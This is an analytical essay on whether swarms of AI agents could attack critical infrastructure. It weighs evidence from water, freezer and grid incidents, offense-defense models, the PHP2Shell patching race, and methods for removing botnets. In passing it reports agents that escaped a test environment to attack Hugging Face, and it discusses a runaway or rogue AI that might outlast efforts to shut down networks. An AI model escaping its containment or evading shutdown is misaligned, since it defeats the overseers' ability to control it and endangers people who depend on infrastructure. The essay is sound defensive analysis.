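There is good evidence for the first part of this claim. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA found attackers using AI to write programs that exploit Siemens controllers, and judged that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required". In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks explains that attackers once had to obtain such devices or study their manuals. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using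 key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports tests in which Claude could help develop attack strategies against controllers that water utilities use.

This is mostly knowledge about products, which is public. Knowledge about a site is harder to get, because utilities and their suppliers keep detailed plans private and AI companies can't train models on documents they don't have. A state could buy and study the equipment, or steal the plans, and agents would then help it understand them much faster. Hultquist's argument is therefore stronger for attackers who already have money or access than for an agent starting with neither.

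BlueDot Impact argues more broadly that AI cuts the preparation for an attack from years to months and the attack itself from hours to minutes. It cites an experiment in which AI models broke into half of the test networks, each with 25 to 50 computers, in 12 to 70 minutes and for less than a dollar. The experiment shows that agents can get through the early stages of an attack quickly. But the test networks imitated office networks, so the experiment gives little evidence of how long agents would need to learn how a power station works.

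Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources from 2015 to January 2026 and found the evidence strongest for attacks in which AI assists people or works partly by itself, and weaker for attacks in which AI breaks into infrastructure with no human help. Agents have since become much better at breaking in, but most of the later attacks did not reach the machinery. The Swiss break-ins caused no major outages, the July attackers took data, and in Monterrey Claude failed to guess the passwords that might have led to the water utility's controls.

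The review contains less about how damage would spread. Of its sources, 157 dealt with new abilities to attack or defend, and only 23 with failures that pass from one system to another. Thapa and colleagues attribute the small number to the difficulty of observing such cascades.

People still seem to spend a long time preparing attacks on industrial equipment. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) describes research by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 on a group linked to Iran. In 2023 the group put slogans on operators' screens. It then spent 18 months assembling tools for controllers from several manufacturers, and can now change a controller's instructions and show operators false readings. False readings are particularly dangerous because staff who think everything is normal have no reason to switch to manual control.

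### Water utilities and freezers

In July 2026, attackers targeted more than 100 American water systems (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*). Some utilities told residents to boil their water and took their systems offline to run them manually (Lyngaas 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). Sabin adds that the hackers changed the water pressure in some towns, where officials issued the boil-water notices as a precaution.

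It is easy to misjudge whether AI was involved in the water attacks. CBINEWS wrote in mid-August that there was no evidence of it. Most of the victims were small community systems whose controllers were open to the internet with weak or default passwords. The five agencies issued their warning about AI-written programs a few days after the CBINEWS report, and Sabin described the device it concerned as having played a key role in the water attacks. But that warning was about Siemens controllers, while The Munich Eye's *Multiple US States Report Cyberattacks Targeting Water Facilities* reports that the water attackers had mainly exploited Rockwell Automation controllers.

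There were probably two related sets of events. In the first, people broke into Rockwell controllers and disrupted water supplies, with no public sign that they used AI. In the second, people used AI to write programs for Siemens controllers, including some in the water sector, which the agencies judged to be reconnaissance and preparation for later attacks. The same group could be behind both, since Unit 42 found that the Iranian-linked group had tools for several manufacturers' products. However, TechRadar describes the attribution of the water attacks as uncertain.

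Around the same time, a break-in led a British power plant to shut down for four days. The Telegraph, whose report Sabin cites, blamed Iran-backed hackers and said the shutdown did not affect the country's wider power supply. A grid has to cope with the loss of a single power station fairly often, so an attacker needs to disable many at once to cause a large blackout.

The freezer attacks did more damage and took less skill. In October, attackers took over refrigeration controls at about 700 businesses in France. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports that a second wave on 2 November hit more than 50 shops in Belgium and others in several countries. The attackers set some freezers to 50°C. A supermarket manager in Sweden said that "everything is ruined".

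ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) puts the cost of the hack at millions of dollars. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace said that the attackers got in through default passwords and outdated software, without using zero-days. They would not have needed AI to do this, and Belgium's cybersecurity agency said it didn't yet know whether they had used it.

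These attacks suggest that a swarm could do physical harm most easily through devices that work the same way in many places. Every freezer does the same job, so an attacker doesn't need building plans or knowledge of the business to spoil food. The controllers also came from a few manufacturers, so a method that worked in one shop would work in many others. Agents could search for such devices across the world and attack them all on the same night.

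Repairs, however, happen one shop at a time. A butcher in Athens waited two hours for a technician to regain control of a refrigeration unit, although the meat survived. If 700 businesses each needed two hours, a hundred technicians would be busy for 14 hours, and a lot of food would have thawed by then. Some units in Belgium needed physical modification as well as new software. Danfoss, which made some of the controllers, had stopped supporting its older products, partly because new European law would have required it to keep providing security updates.

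### Fifty generators

A power grid is a much harder target than a freezer, but a long blackout would stop nearly everything else. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, estimates what one would cost. In its scenario, hackers damage power stations in the eastern United States. SecurityWeek's *Cyber Attack on Power Grid Could Top $1 Trillion in Damage* gives the number of damaged generators as 50. Fifteen states and Washington DC lose power, affecting 93 million people. Deaths rise as health and safety systems fail. Ports close, and water supplies falter as electric pumps stop.

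In the main versions of the scenario, the attack removes about a tenth of the region's generating capacity. Supply and demand have to stay almost exactly equal, so the sudden loss triggers a protective shutdown of the rest of the grid. In the middle version, restoring half of the power takes up to three days and restoring 90 per cent takes three weeks. Lloyd's estimated the total cost to the American economy at $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Insurers would pay between $21.4 billion and $71.1 billion of this.

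Lloyd's considered such an attack unlikely and stressed that the scenario was not a prediction. But it judged the attack likely enough that insurers had to be able to survive it, a requirement that covers events expected at least once in 200 years. Lloyd's published few details of the method for security reasons, so outsiders can't fully check whether the attack would work.

Software can damage a generator in principle. In a 2007 test, American government researchers destroyed one by sending commands to its controls. However, they had turned off its protective equipment first, and specialists disagree about whether attackers could do the same to a working power station. The scenario in *Business Blackout* depends on attackers damaging fifty generators.

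A later threat model, written during a two-week research sprint, adapts the scenario to AI and finds the long blackout hard to explain. Around 60 per cent of American generating capacity consists of gas turbines and renewables, which can restart quickly if undamaged. Steam plants take 18 to 24 hours. If attackers destroyed a tenth of the capacity, the rest could therefore be running again in about a day. To keep half of the supply off for longer, they would have to damage around 400 large generators.

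One day may be optimistic, because the 2003 blackout lasted two days even though nobody had attacked the equipment. But the one-day estimate is a good reason to doubt that a blackout would last three weeks unless something else delayed the recovery.

Lloyd's suggests that the companies might not dare to reconnect their power stations until they knew what had damaged the generators. Colonial Pipeline behaved in much the same way. According to the threat model, fear could prolong a blackout, but it would probably last only if the attackers struck again during the recovery. The model's most plausible route to more than $100 billion of damage therefore depends as much on how frightened officials react as on broken machines.

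The threat model puts the chance of an attack that brings down a whole American grid region at 0.1 to 1 per cent a year, which it calls a subjective guess. It was written when OpenAI's o1-preview could solve only 2.5 per cent of professional-level hacking challenges. Models that can break into a hardened network have since made part of the attack much easier, so the guess is probably too low for attackers who have them. However, the price of a replica power station has not fallen comparably.

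### Fast preparation and early discovery

AI might change an attack's odds of success most during preparation. Attackers who want to disable many sites at once must get into each one, learn how it works, and stay hidden until they are ready. Utilities often buy the same controllers, so breaking into 50 power stations takes less than 50 times the work of breaking into one. But every additional site gives defenders another chance to notice the intrusion.

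Suppose, as an invented example, that each site has a 1 per cent chance per week of finding the intruders, and that one discovery alerts all the others. The chance of remaining hidden is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of sites times the number of weeks:

| Sites | Time inside the networks | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26 weeks | about 1 in 470,000 |
| 50 | 1 week | 61% |
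| 400 | 1 week | 2% |

If fast agents could cut the preparation from six months to a week, keeping the attack in Lloyd's scenario secret would go from practically impossible to fairly likely. An attack on 400 generators would probably still fail.

The figures overstate the agents' advantage because intruders who work at full speed are easier to detect. But hackers linked to the Chinese government stayed inside American infrastructure for years, which suggests that many sites are much less likely to find an intruder than the figures imply. If each site had a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the intruder each week, human attackers could stay hidden in all 50 sites for six months about 27 per cent of the time. Speed therefore helps an attacker most at sites that are likely to detect intruders.

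### What happened in Ukraine

Real attacks on power grids have been far smaller than the one in *Business Blackout*. On 23 December 2015, Russian hackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. They had been inside the networks for more than six months, according to BlueDot Impact, and the attack itself took about 30 minutes.

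The companies stopped trusting their computers and sent crews to the substations to switch the electricity back on by hand, which restored power within one to six hours. The hackers had also damaged software and equipment in the control systems, and the companies were still working without some of it months later.

The hackers attacked again in December 2016 with malware that could operate a substation's breakers automatically. It cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, until crews again restored it manually. The hackers also tried to use the malware to disable devices that protect the lines from dangerous currents, but a programming error prevented this. If it had worked, engineers might have damaged their equipment when they reconnected it.

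Capable agents would be good at finding that sort of error, so a similar attack today might do more damage, though the agents would not have stopped a crew from driving to a substation. Ukraine may have recovered faster than other places would, because its engineers were used to working by hand. Utilities that rely more heavily on automation could take longer.

### Counting the cost

Amodei's warning mentioned damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. No cyberattack has yet come close to that.

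| Event | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada (accident) | $4 billion to $10 billion |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 (accident) | $5.4 billion for the largest American companies |
| NotPetya, 2017 (attack) | more than $10 billion |
| Weaver and Paxson's worst-case worm (imagined in 2004) | $50 billion or more |
| *Business Blackout* (imagined in 2015) | $243 billion to more than $1 trillion |
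| Amodei's swarm (feared for 2027) | hundreds of billions |

The figures measure different things. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The $5.4 billion estimate, from the insurance firm Parametrix, covers only direct losses at Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. Lloyd's counted lost economic output over five years, including indirect effects. Still, even $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean, is about twenty times the usual estimate for NotPetya.

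NotPetya is the best evidence that damage on this scale is possible without damaging any machinery. It wiped its victims' computers and halted the shipping company Maersk for a week. BlueDot Impact says Maersk accounts for a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. NotPetya's victims outside Ukraine were mostly accidental, and a swarm that chose its targets and kept finding new ways in could plausibly do several times as much damage.

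In 2004, Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, who had helped to analyse the worms of 2001, tried to estimate the most damage a worm could do. They imagined a state releasing a highly destructive worm against widely used parts of Microsoft Windows, and speculated that it could cause $50 billion or more in direct damage in the United States, which is more than $80 billion in today's money. The economy also depends far more on computers now, so a similar calculation might well reach hundreds of billions.

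Whether a blackout could reach that figure depends mostly on how long it lasts. At the 2003 blackout's cost per person, two days without power for the 93 million people in Lloyd's scenario would cost roughly $7 billion to $19 billion in 2003 prices. Longer blackouts probably cost more per day, as food spoils and backup generators run out of fuel. But if engineers could restore most of the power in a day or two, the cost of the blackout in *Business Blackout* would be closer to NotPetya's than to the figure in Amodei's warning.

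So Amodei's figure is high but not absurd, and losses that large do not require physical destruction. They would also fall well short of a collapse. The American economy produced about $18 trillion in 2015, so even the extreme version of Lloyd's scenario would have cost about 1 per cent of five years' output. That would be terrible, and people would die, but the country would recover.

### When damage would last

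A lasting collapse requires attackers to break things faster than people can restore them. The number of sites out of action settles at roughly the number disabled each week times the number of weeks a repair takes. If a swarm disabled ten substations a week and crews restored each in two days, about three would be out at once. If each instead needed a new transformer that took a year to arrive, about 520 would be out by the end of the year.

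Repair time matters as much as the number of attacks. Large transformers and generators are the main worry, because manufacturers build them to order over many months and utilities keep few spares. Erased computers are usually easier to replace, unless the attack also destroys the backups or disables the companies that would replace them.

The calculation assumes that the swarm can keep attacking at the same rate, but defenders can prevent that by disconnecting whatever still works. The butcher in Athens turned off the Wi-Fi to the refrigeration units, and American water utilities switched to manual control. Disconnecting would be expensive and sometimes dangerous for large organisations, because they have too few staff to run everything by hand for long. But agents can't attack a pump that isn't connected to a network, and people can keep it disconnected for as long as the danger lasts.

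## Whether defenders gain as much from the same agents

Disconnecting a pump is a last resort. Defenders would much rather repair flaws before anyone exploits them, and AI agents can help with that too. When Steinhardt predicted in 2023 that a 2030 model could attack many targets in parallel, readers objected that defenders could run the same model first. If so, a scenario that gives the attacker a million agents and everyone else none is biased in the attacker's favor.

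One reader illustrated the objection with hours of work. Someone who spends 100 hours attacking a system might get in if its owner spent only 10 hours securing it. Someone who spends 100,000 hours attacking a similar system will have a much harder time if its owner spent 1,000 hours, even though the ratio of attacking hours to securing hours has risen from 10 to 100. A program has a limited number of flaws, and a careful enough owner may find and fix them all.

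### Ten flaws and two searchers

Two researchers at Oxford had already worked out a version of this argument. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, the defender finds *D* of them at random, and the defender repairs everything that the defender finds. The attacker is left with the flaws that only the attacker found. On average, there are

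*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

of these, as long as neither side looks for more flaws than exist. The table applies the formula to a program with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort. Its last column assumes that each side finds exactly the number shown.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days left to the attacker, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
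| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort by both gives the attacker more zero-days. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender has repaired most of those the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall, which is far more than twice as useful when it covers the whole border as when it covers half, because an army can walk around the shorter wall.

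The last column is less encouraging for defenders. If a single zero-day is enough to get in, a defender who repairs nine flaws out of ten is hardly safer than one who repairs a single flaw. But if the attacker needs two zero-days to get through two layers of protection, the same effort helps a great deal. When each side finds five of the ten flaws, the attacker has two or more zero-days about 90 per cent of the time, but when each side finds nine, the attacker never has more than one. So defenders gain most from AI agents if they also divide their networks and don't rely on any one barrier.

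Garfinkel and Dafoe add that automated tools may find the same flaws as each other more often than human experts do, which would favour the defender. Copies of a model share blind spots, so an attacker who uses the same model as the defender will mostly find flaws that the defender has already repaired. The defender is in more danger if the attacker has a better model, or if the defender never used a model to look for flaws. The best open-weight models recently trailed the best closed models by about four months, so defenders who get early access to a new closed model have roughly that long before criminals can download something similar. Defenders would not have this head start against a runaway swarm of a company's newest, unreleased agents.

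The formula assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. Programmers constantly do, and AI now helps them write much more code. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect defenders to win in the long run only if they can find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the question as unsettled. It notes that tools for detecting flaws can also help attackers, and lists how to steer the balance towards defence as an open question. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking whether the balance favours attackers or defenders is probably not very useful, because the goal is to push it towards defence in any case. That is reasonable advice for a government choosing what to fund, but a forecaster can't estimate a swarm's chance of success without a view on how well defenders will do.

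### Finding a flaw is faster than fixing it everywhere

In this model, a flaw stops mattering as soon as the defender finds it. In reality, somebody has to write, test and publish a fix, and then the owner of every affected machine has to install it. Agents can greatly speed up the writing, testing and publishing, but they help much less when an owner is busy or doesn't know that the machine exists.

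Attackers can also use a published repair to find the flaw, by comparing the old program with the new one. After the Code Red worm of 2001, people repaired slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in eleven days. If the number still vulnerable kept halving every eleven days, an attacker who needed a month to turn a published repair into an attack would find 15 per cent of the machines still vulnerable, while one whose agents needed a day would find 94 per cent. AI can therefore make published repairs more dangerous for owners who are slow to install them, even if it finds no flaws that defenders have missed.

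Some machines never get the repair. The *Home Router Security Report 2020*, from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, examined 127 models of home router and found flaws in all of them. The manufacturers of 46 had not released a security update in the previous year, so their owners could not have installed a repair however quickly they acted.

### The PHP emergency

The PHP flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell are the best test so far of what defenders can do with a head start. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could see how to exploit them. In 2026 a team at Calif, with help from AI, worked out how to use them in an attack.

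The team reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. Months of secret preparation followed to get fixes to the largest web hosts before attackers learned of the flaws. PHP's developers released the fixes to everyone else on 21 October.

The secret was mostly kept, but some attackers knew about the flaws before the patches came out. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October and says mass activity began shortly after the release. Most of these attempts seem to have failed. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, describes "limited success" among criminals. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that attackers did get into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable.

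Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that attackers compromised 24 firewalls in four countries. Operators can easily overlook firewalls in an emergency about websites. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had advised them on 21 October, in *Hot topics* (2026), to check web servers and other devices that contain PHP.

Before the release, many people expected something much worse. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, later asked whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks can't settle this by itself, because either an exaggerated danger or successful preparation could explain it. But the attempts before the release mean that somebody had a working attack while most websites were still vulnerable, so the danger was real. Whittaker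 credits the coordinated preparation, but also thinks defenders were lucky that the two flaws were hard to exploit.

According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI says frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. That may well be true, but attackers had caught up by the time ordinary website owners could install the fix. Whittaker thinks the early attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves.

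In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers rarely rediscover a flaw that a defender has found, so defenders gain little by looking for flaws to repair. If several groups with similar AI models now find the same flaws within months, his argument is much weaker and each repair is worth more. Keeping a flaw secret while preparing the repair also becomes riskier. Dan Lorenc's team found a PHP flaw in one night after hearing a rumour, which is evidence both that repairs are worth more and that secrecy is riskier.

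### Installing repairs within a day

In November, after the first confirmed attacks with AI agents in Switzerland, NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* recommended that companies install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours of release. If every company did this, an attacker who needed a day to study each update would find almost no systems still open to attack.

Much of the centre's other advice doesn't depend on speed. It told companies to connect fewer systems to the internet, require more than a password to log in, and give each user as little access as possible. These measures would have stopped many of the reported break-ins, which relied on weak passwords and known flaws. The centre's director, Florian Schütz, said in Constantin's report on the attacks that without a flaw, agents "cannot get into a system".

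Frequent emergencies make a 24-hour deadline harder to meet. On 17 November, less than four weeks after the PHP release, Oracle published eleven security fixes for Java, another widely used programming language. The next day the NCSC told operators to deal immediately with a critical Java flaw.

Hurried repairs can also break things. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on the rush to repair flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attack had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. So only the NSA's outage is good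 evidence of the risk from hurried repairs.

That risk could still add up. Suppose a hospital has to install an emergency repair every four weeks, and each untested repair has a 2 per cent chance of disabling an important system. Over a year, the hospital would have about a 23 per cent chance of at least one such failure. Its managers might reasonably prefer to test each repair for a week, which would give attackers six more days. AI agents could help by testing repairs on a copy of the hospital's systems, but many hospitals don't have one.

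### Organisations that take years

Garfinkel and Dafoe compare attackers and defenders who both increase their efforts. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organisations with outdated security, points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result only helps companies that invest in defence. If only the attacker's effort grows, the attacker gains. In the example with ten flaws, if the attacker's agents found all ten while the defender still found only one, the attacker would have nine zero-days.

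Small utilities, schools and hospitals often cannot fix their systems quickly. A water utility may have nobody whose main job is security, and a hospital may not be able to turn off a scanner that patients need, or change its software without the manufacturer's approval. Replacing old equipment can take many years. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, two months after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited.

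Owners may not act even after a well-publicised attack. On 10 November, weeks after attackers began to tamper with European freezers, the NCSC warned that operators had still not protected all their cooling controls. According to the Swiss government, Swiss operators of critical infrastructure reported 200 attacks in the first half of 2026, up from 145 in the previous six months. Part of the increase may come from operators getting used to reporting attacks, which became compulsory only in April 2025, but the figures give no sign that defenders are gaining an advantage.

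On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the text of their open letter, describes a "defenders' window" in which organisations can use AI to repair weaknesses that have built up for years.

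The signatories asked every organisation to treat security with the urgency of an ongoing incident. They suggested using cheaper models to check everything and the most capable ones for the hardest problems. They said an operator that can't repair a system without interrupting an essential service should protect the system another way, such as by restricting who can reach it. They asked governments to pay for defence at services that lack staff or money, and AI companies to provide funding, practical help and access to models.

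This advice addresses the right obstacle, since a water utility with no security staff needs somebody to install repairs more than a longer list of flaws. The signatories also proposed judging progress by how many organisations are protected and whether the repairs work, which is better than counting the flaws AI finds. But the letter commits nobody to a sum or date, and many signatories would profit if organisations bought more AI and security products. The Swiss break-ins three months later suggest that some organisations had not yet used the window even to change their default passwords.

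### Training agents to attack

Defenders may know about a flaw and wrongly think it harmless, as the PHP bugs of 2024 illustrate. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to predict how attacks will happen as well as look for flaws. They argue that current defensive tools are poor at such prediction, and that an agent trained to attack could show which flaws an attacker would use. Defenders could then repair those first, which would help most where few repairs are possible, as in a hospital that can interrupt its systems only a few times a year.

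They also think that attackers will get such agents whatever developers do. Removing examples of hacking from a model's training data doesn't remove its general ability to reason about programs. A filter that checks one request at a time can miss an attack made up of harmless-looking steps. And developers can't add new safeguards to open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Zhuo and colleagues make three proposals:

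- Researchers should build tests that cover every stage of an attack, because existing ones leave out important stages such as combining several flaws.
- Developers should train agents specifically to find flaws in real software, instead of giving a general model a fixed procedure to follow.
- Rules should confine attacking agents to audited test networks, and developers should use what these agents learn to train other agents that only defend.

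The case for better tests is strong, and UK AISI's hardened network has since provided a better test. The proposal to confine the agents is much weaker, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment. Zhuo and colleagues expect gated models to leak, and leaking a model trained to attack would be unusually harmful. It is also unclear how an agent could learn to find flaws for defenders without becoming useful to attackers, since both need the same knowledge.

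So their conclusion depends on how far ahead attackers would otherwise get. Defenders lose little by training their own agents if criminals can soon download ones as good as any that defenders could train. But the proposal could create the danger it is meant to prevent if the best attacking agents would exist only because defenders had built them.

### How defenders remove a botnet

Defenders don't need to prevent every break-in if they can reliably remove the intruder afterwards. They have a lot of practice with ordinary botnets, and have mostly used four methods:

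- *Taking the controller's addresses.* Machines infected by the Conficker worm of 2008 looked for orders at 250 new web addresses a day. Companies and researchers predicted the list and registered the addresses first.
- *Seizing the servers.* In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers behind the Emotet botnet. They then used the botnet's own update system to remove the malware from victims' computers.
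- *Misleading the machines.* The Gameover Zeus botnet had no central server, because infected machines passed orders to one another. In 2014 investigators fed the machines false contact lists, so that they reported to computers the investigators controlled.
- *Cleaning devices remotely.* In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted malware that Chinese state hackers had put on hundreds of American routers.

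The controllers in these cases also adapted. Conficker's creators released a new version that generated 50,000 possible addresses a day, which forced the defenders to organise help from address registries in about a hundred countries. Emotet's operators rebuilt their botnet within ten months of the police operation. An agent could adapt faster than these human controllers, changing its addresses within minutes of losing one. It could also write different malware for each machine, so that studying one sample would no longer help defenders recognise the rest.

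An agent that adapts to each device has to examine the device and exchange messages with the computer that runs its model, which creates traffic defenders can look for. Devices that follow fixed instructions can stay quiet for weeks. Defenders can also use agents to track the attacker's changes, and internet companies can see far more of the network than an intruder can.

Defenders don't have to find every infected device at once. The growth equation that Staniford and colleagues used for worms needs only one more term to include removal:

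*da/dt* = *K a* (1 − *a*) − *c a*

Here *c* is the rate at which people clean infected devices, and a cleaned device can catch the infection again. If *c* is smaller than *K*, the infected share settles at 1 − *c*/*K*. Suppose each infected device can infect two others a week at the start. If people take a week on average to remove an infection, about half of the vulnerable devices will stay infected at any time. If they take less than three and a half days, the botnet shrinks until it disappears.

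Removing malware from a device and patching the flaw that let it in normally keeps the device out of the botnet for good. The FBI's 2023 operation did not achieve this, because many of the routers were too old to receive patches from their manufacturers, and restarting one could leave it open to infection again. An agent that keeps finding new flaws could reinfect patched devices too. Amodei's "persistent" botnet is therefore most plausible if its agents can find new flaws faster than owners install patches, which also determines whether the agents get in initially.

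### Turning off the internet

If removal failed, governments might consider shutting down the networks the agents use. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND examined this option in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He also considered high-altitude nuclear explosions, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics, and specialised AI that would fight the rogue one. He concluded that existing technical tools might not be effective against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world.

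A country can disconnect itself from the internet. In January 2011 the Egyptian government ordered internet providers to stop telling other networks how to reach them, and most of the country was offline for about five days. Nobody can give such an order to the whole world. The internet is made up of varied, separately managed networks, which would make it hard for a swarm to take over but also make it hard for governments to turn off. If a few countries refused to disconnect, the agents could still have somewhere to run.

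Shutting down the internet would not stop agents inside a data centre, since its computers can communicate with one another without it. A shutdown could limit an attack by keeping agents away from new targets while people cleaned the machines the agents had already reached. But most owners get software fixes over the internet, so a government that shut it down would have to deliver them another way.
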